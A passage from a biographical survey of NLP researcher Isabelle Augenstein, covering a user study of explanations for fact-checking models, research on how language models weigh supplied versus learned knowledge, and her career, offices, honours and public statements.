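*Show me the evidence* tested whether explanations of this kind help people decide when to rely on a system. Warren and colleagues divided 208 crowdworkers, all native English speakers, into three groups. The first saw CLUE's explanations of the model's uncertainty, the second saw ordinary explanations of the verdict, and the third saw only the verdict and the certainty score. The researchers had lightly edited the explanations for consistency.

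All participants judged the same eight claims, with up to five minutes per claim. The model's verdict was wrong on half of them. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and then had to choose between using the model's verdict and doing more research.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
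| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

People in all three groups could tell correct verdicts from wrong ones fairly well. But the explanations made no statistically significant difference to how often they relied on the model, whether it was right or wrong. Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, so their ratings were a poor measure of whether the explanations improved their decisions. Some found the uncertainty explanations confusing.

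The explanations did not significantly increase reliance on wrong verdicts either, unlike those in some earlier studies. Warren and colleagues suggest that this is because the explanations referred to specific evidence that people could check. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen, and all but three opened some of it. In earlier studies, where the evidence was on other websites, people followed the links to it 10% to 28% of the time.

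All three groups had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot establish whether that access protected people from bad advice. Far fewer people read all the evidence when they had an explanation, which could matter more if the explanation misrepresented its sources.

Participants seemed to misplace their trust in two ways. They used the model's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was lower, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. The participants could not have known this, but the result shows how readily a percentage can influence people when it carries no information. Some also treated statistics in a document as a sign of a respectable source, although the researchers had removed the names of all the sources.

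### Supplied text and learned knowledge

The explanations in these studies all refer to the evidence on the screen. But, as with any retrieval-augmented LLM, the verdict on the windmill claim might have come from what the model learned in training. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) discusses her group's research on when a model uses parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and stores in its weights, and when it uses contextual knowledge, which it receives with the question. The paper is the written version of a keynote she gave in April 2025 at ECIR, an information retrieval conference.

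Sara Marjanovic, who had led the Reddit study, and her colleagues built a set of questions called DynamicQA to examine conflicts between what a model has learned and the text it is given. Some of its facts never change, some change over time, and some depend on a person's point of view. The researchers gave models texts that contradicted what they had learned and measured how far the answers shifted. Manipulated texts easily changed answers about permanent facts, while answers about changeable facts were harder to shift, the opposite of what one would hope. This is a problem for retrieval-augmented systems, since a main reason for giving a model new documents is to correct outdated information.

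Those texts were artificial, so Lovisa Hagström and colleagues built DRUID from real claims and documents that a search had returned. Direct conflicts with a model's learned knowledge were rare in this material, and models rejected the supplied text less often than artificial tests had suggested. They relied most on documents that closely resembled the claim and on articles from fact-checking sites, possibly because these are assertive and to the point. They were less faithful to long documents. None of these features alone predicted when a model would fail to use a document. The reliance on finished fact-checks also conflicts with the interviews, in which professionals wanted to see original records.

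Hagström and others then compared techniques for making models use the supplied text properly, from simple changes to the prompt to interventions inside the network. No technique was best overall. Larger models did better on average, but a smaller model could beat them with the right technique. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), by another group, describes an obstacle to intervening inside the network. Researchers had identified attention heads that favour the supplied text and others that favour learned knowledge, but later work found that these heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changes only slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not steer a model reliably towards either source.

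## Professorship, honours, present offices and public statements

Augenstein became a full professor in October 2022, five years after she arrived in Copenhagen. She was 33, and the University of Copenhagen announced that she was the youngest female professor in Denmark. She had found this out herself through a Google search, according to *Isabelle Augenstein is Denmark's youngest female professor*, an article in the university's independent newspaper, the University Post. Neither the announcement nor the article gives another source for the claim.

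She attributed her quick rise partly to leaving Heidelberg with only half a master's degree completed, since English universities do not require a full one for a PhD. Her interest in research began with her father, a research chemist who took her to his lab and gave demonstrations at birthday parties that caused "quite a few explosions". She specialised in computer science at school from the age of 16, but also liked mathematics, languages, philosophy and psychology, and chose NLP because it combined them.

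Augenstein told the University Post that gender bias still makes it harder for women to build a research career, so people should highlight women's results separately. In the university's announcement, she said that many talented people never become researchers because they cannot keep moving between countries. She had lived in three herself. In *Isabelle Augenstein*, her member profile for the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, she recalls that her last move came after the Brexit vote, when she left Britain with her British partner.

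She also discussed her study of politicians on Reddit in the announcement, and misdescribed one of its results. She said users call men by their surnames or full names, but the study found that full names were more common for women.

### The NLP section, 2021 to 2026

Augenstein had led DIKU's NLP section for almost two years when she was promoted. The department created the section at the start of 2021, when its NLP group had grown too large to remain part of another unit. Augenstein was then an associate professor, and the other three faculty members were Desmond Elliott, Daniel Hershcovich and Anders Søgaard, who was already a full professor. The section also had 11 postdocs, 15 PhD students and 10 visitors, and was about to fill seven more positions.

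In the University of Copenhagen's announcement of the new section, Augenstein argued that it would make the department more visible abroad and noted that Stanford, Edinburgh and Melbourne had similar ones. CSRankings, which ranks universities by their papers at leading conferences, already placed Copenhagen fifth in Europe in NLP for 2010 to 2020 and second for 2017 to 2020. That ranking covers the whole university and rewards the number of papers, so it is a weak measure of their quality or influence.

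The section worked with companies that sell language technology, such as chatbots and content moderation, and with others that wanted help with decisions in law, medicine or education. Augenstein said that NLP tools now matched people on certain tasks, but that difficult tasks and those with little data still needed much research. In 2022 she described NLP as a fairly minor field in Denmark, although the number of people working on it at DIKU had risen from eight to 30 since her arrival.

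Her term as head ended in April 2026, and the section seems to have disappeared at around the same time. The University of Copenhagen's *Organisation* page still listed it in about October 2025. The department's current list of section heads, on the university's *Management* page, has seven sections, with none for NLP but one for artificial intelligence under Stefan Sommer. According to the university's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, that section covers NLP, including automatic fact-checking, as well as computer vision, medical imaging and statistics. Part of it is in the Østervold Observatory, where CopeNLU has its offices. Most likely, the department merged NLP into this broader section.

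### Present offices

Besides her professorship and the joint leadership of CopeNLU, Augenstein holds these posts:

| Post | Since |
|---|---|
| Deputy head of department for research, DIKU | May 2026 |
| Deputy chair, UCPH AI | November 2025 |
| General chair, EACL 2027 | 2025 |
| Co-lead for speech and language, Pioneer Centre for AI | March 2023 |
| Member of the advisory research committee of TrygFonden, a Danish foundation | 2026 |

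The first position makes her one of four people in the department's executive management, along with head of department Ken Friis Larsen, a deputy head for teaching and a head of administration.

UCPH AI coordinates the university's research, teaching and innovation in artificial intelligence. The university launched it at the end of October 2025 as part of a package that the rector, David Dreyer Lassen, presented in the University of Copenhagen's *Rector* (2025). Lassen wanted Denmark and Europe to help shape a technology driven by powerful American and Chinese companies. The package also included professional courses in AI and plans to help carry out two new EU strategies, one on applying AI and one on using it in science. The University of Copenhagen's *UCPH AI* page describes the initiative as a gateway for companies, public institutions and other outside partners.

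A committee of two administrators and 12 professors from five faculties runs UCPH AI. Its members serve for two years, and the chair and deputy chair have overall responsibility, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Steering Committee* page. The chair is a professor of anthropology.

The university has since added a second, better-funded effort. In September 2026 Morten Axel Pedersen became its first deputy prorector for AI, with DKK 110 million over three years for an AI office, a task force, several AI labs and better IT. The University Post's *Here is UCPH's new deputy prorector for AI* describes these plans but doesn't mention UCPH AI's committee, so it is unclear how the two efforts will divide the work.

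Augenstein was a programme chair of EACL 2023 with Andreas Vlachos, her co-author on the imitation-learning paper from Sheffield. EACL is the conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in NLP. Programme chairs run the selection of papers, while a general chair has overall charge of the conference.

Her post at the Pioneer Centre is harder to confirm. The centre is a national research collaboration that DIKU hosts and four other Danish universities help to lead, with research divided into seven "collaboratories". On 1 March 2023, Augenstein succeeded Søgaard as a co-lead of the speech and language collaboratory, and CopeNLU moved to the observatory in connection with the appointment. According to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Acclaimed researchers appointed as co-leads at P1*, co-leads direct research in their area,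 mentor PhD students and postdocs, plan projects and funding, and help to recruit people from abroad. Augenstein said the centre's size and long time frame would let researchers explore "moon-shot ideas", and she hoped its events would bring together Danish researchers spread over several universities.

Augenstein probably still holds the post of leader for speech and language at the Pioneer Centre for AI. The best evidence is the centre's home page, which in August 2026 named her and Christian Hardmeier as the leaders in that area. Her personal website also lists the post, but its latest news item is from April 2025 and it still calls her head of the NLP section. Her signature in CopeNLU's call for applicants in spring 2026 does not mention the post, nor does the employment list in her CV of May 2026. The CV's omission is weak evidence that she has left, because the list has no entry for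 the post even in 2023, when she certainly held it.

### Honours

The Hartmann Foundation gave Augenstein its Diploma Prize in April 2023, with DKK 150,000 in cash. The prize goes to younger people whom the foundation expects to make a valuable contribution to Danish society.

The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elected her to its natural science class in 2024. She had spent the previous three years in its Young Academy, for researchers earlier in their careers. She said she expected membership to include discussions across disciplines, events on questions that matter to society, and a dialogue about research policy.

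Augenstein received the Karen Spärck Jones Award for 2024 in April 2025 at the ECIR conference, where she gave her keynote on parametric and contextual knowledge. The award is named after a British pioneer of information retrieval. The British Computer Society and the media company Bloomberg give it to researchers whose experiments have advanced the understanding of NLP or information retrieval.

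Other researchers also chose her for senior office in SIGDAT, the ACL interest group that organises EMNLP, a leading NLP conference where she had presented her stance detector in 2016. She was SIGDAT's vice president-elect in 2022, vice president in 2023 and president in 2024.

*Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, which Augenstein wrote with Erik Arakelyan and Zhaoqi Liu, won an outstanding paper award at EACL in 2024. It measures how fragile models are at natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. *emoji2vec*, a paper on representing emojis that dates from her London years, won a workshop's best paper award in 2016. DIKU gave her its award for communicating research in 2017 and 2019.

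### Widening NLP and peer review

Augenstein had done several years of practical work to support women in research before she spoke about the subject in 2022. In 2017 she helped to organise the first workshop for women and underrepresented minorities in NLP, held in Canada alongside the ACL conference. She wrote the application that secured USD 20,000 from the US National Science Foundation, and shared responsibility for a further USD 15,000 from the Computing Research Association for the next workshop. At the 2017 workshop, Elena Kochkina, Maria Liakata and Augenstein also presented a paper on judging stance in conversations about rumours, the task they won at RumourEval that summer.

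The workshop became an annual event called Widening NLP (WiNLP). Augenstein sat on its advisory board from 2018 to 2020 and spoke on a panel at the eighth workshop in November 2024. Since July 2018 she has also helped maintain the BIG Directory, a list of people from underrepresented groups in NLP and their supporters. In 2020 she co-chaired diversity and inclusion at EMNLP.

Her other long-running professional concern is peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers. She and Anna Rogers wrote *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* in 2020. She later helped create a tutorial for reviewers at ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles submissions to the association's conferences. She has been a coordinator of its mentoring programme for reviewers since November 2021.

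### Public statements

In her profile for the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, Augenstein criticised the opacity of current methods, which had also been a concern of her Copenhagen thesis. She considered it a particular problem with large closed models such as ChatGPT that people can reach only through an API, an interface that passes text to the model and returns an answer. She argued that explanations help researchers see when a model makes mistakes and then improve it. They could also help users understand why a platform had automatically removed their posts.

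CLUE, CopeNLU's technique for explaining a model's uncertainty, requires access to the model's attention heads, which an ordinary API does not expose. Some research does not need such access. For example, the test that inserts a word into a claim compares only a model's inputs with its verdicts and explanations.

Her second objection concerns who can do research. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a March 2025 article in Communications of the ACM, she described a growing "disconnect" between universities and industry, and between big technology companies and everyone else. She blamed this on many of the best models being closed source and on LLMs being expensive to train and test on an academic budget. The article opens with the success of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released openly. An open release gives universities access to the model, but they still have to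 pay for the computers.

That may be one reason she hoped for better small models, though the reasons she gave were that they would do less harm to the environment and be usable in more situations. She also expected new LLMs for languages other than English, and hoped for progress on models that handle images or sound as well as text, which she thought were still lacking in early 2025. Other researchers made the article's comments on regulation and the race towards artificial general intelligence.

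In the academy profile, Augenstein says that language models do not understand language. She wrote that they find statistical patterns in text and reuse them in new settings, producing the most probable answers given the text they have seen. This is why they sometimes miss nuances or give answers that seem illogical to people. She finds it exciting to make models behave as if they understood.

Her argument is about how models work, so better performance alone would not refute it. It is also consistent with her 2021 remark that NLP tools had caught up with people on some tasks. But she does not say what understanding would require. Someone who thinks that learning enough of the right patterns amounts to understanding could accept her account of the mechanism and still reject her conclusion.

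She has also spoken to policymakers about her research. In January 2024 she discussed the potential and pitfalls of AI in research at a debate held by the Danish Council for Research and Innovation Policy. In November 2025, at an event at the European Commission marking Denmark's presidency of the EU Council, she spoke about how to detect factual errors made by LLMs. In January 2026 she was a guest on the podcast of the Commission's translation department. The European Commission's *New episode* (2026) says the conversation covers how LLMs work and what users can or cannot expect from them.

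The press items Augenstein lists in her CV include Danish coverage of her research on women in politics during the 2022 general election campaign. They also include articles in the newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* about prejudices in an iPhone update (December 2024) and about the buzzwords and odd fonts that can reveal AI-written text (April 2026).

Augenstein wrote most of her publications on misinformation and society with others, and the positions in them are those of the whole group. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024) has 18 authors, with Augenstein first. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) has 16, ten of whom, including Augenstein, also worked on the earlier paper. It concerns the move from professional fact-checking to schemes such as Community Notes on X, in which users write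 and rate corrections to other people's posts.

CopeNLU also took up the subject in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, a paper that Nadav Borenstein, Greta Warren, Desmond Elliott and Augenstein presented at ACL in July 2025. Three months later, Dustin Wright, Augenstein and five others released *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*. It concerns the risk that people who rely on LLMs will come across an ever narrower range of knowledge, which is a separate danger from false information.
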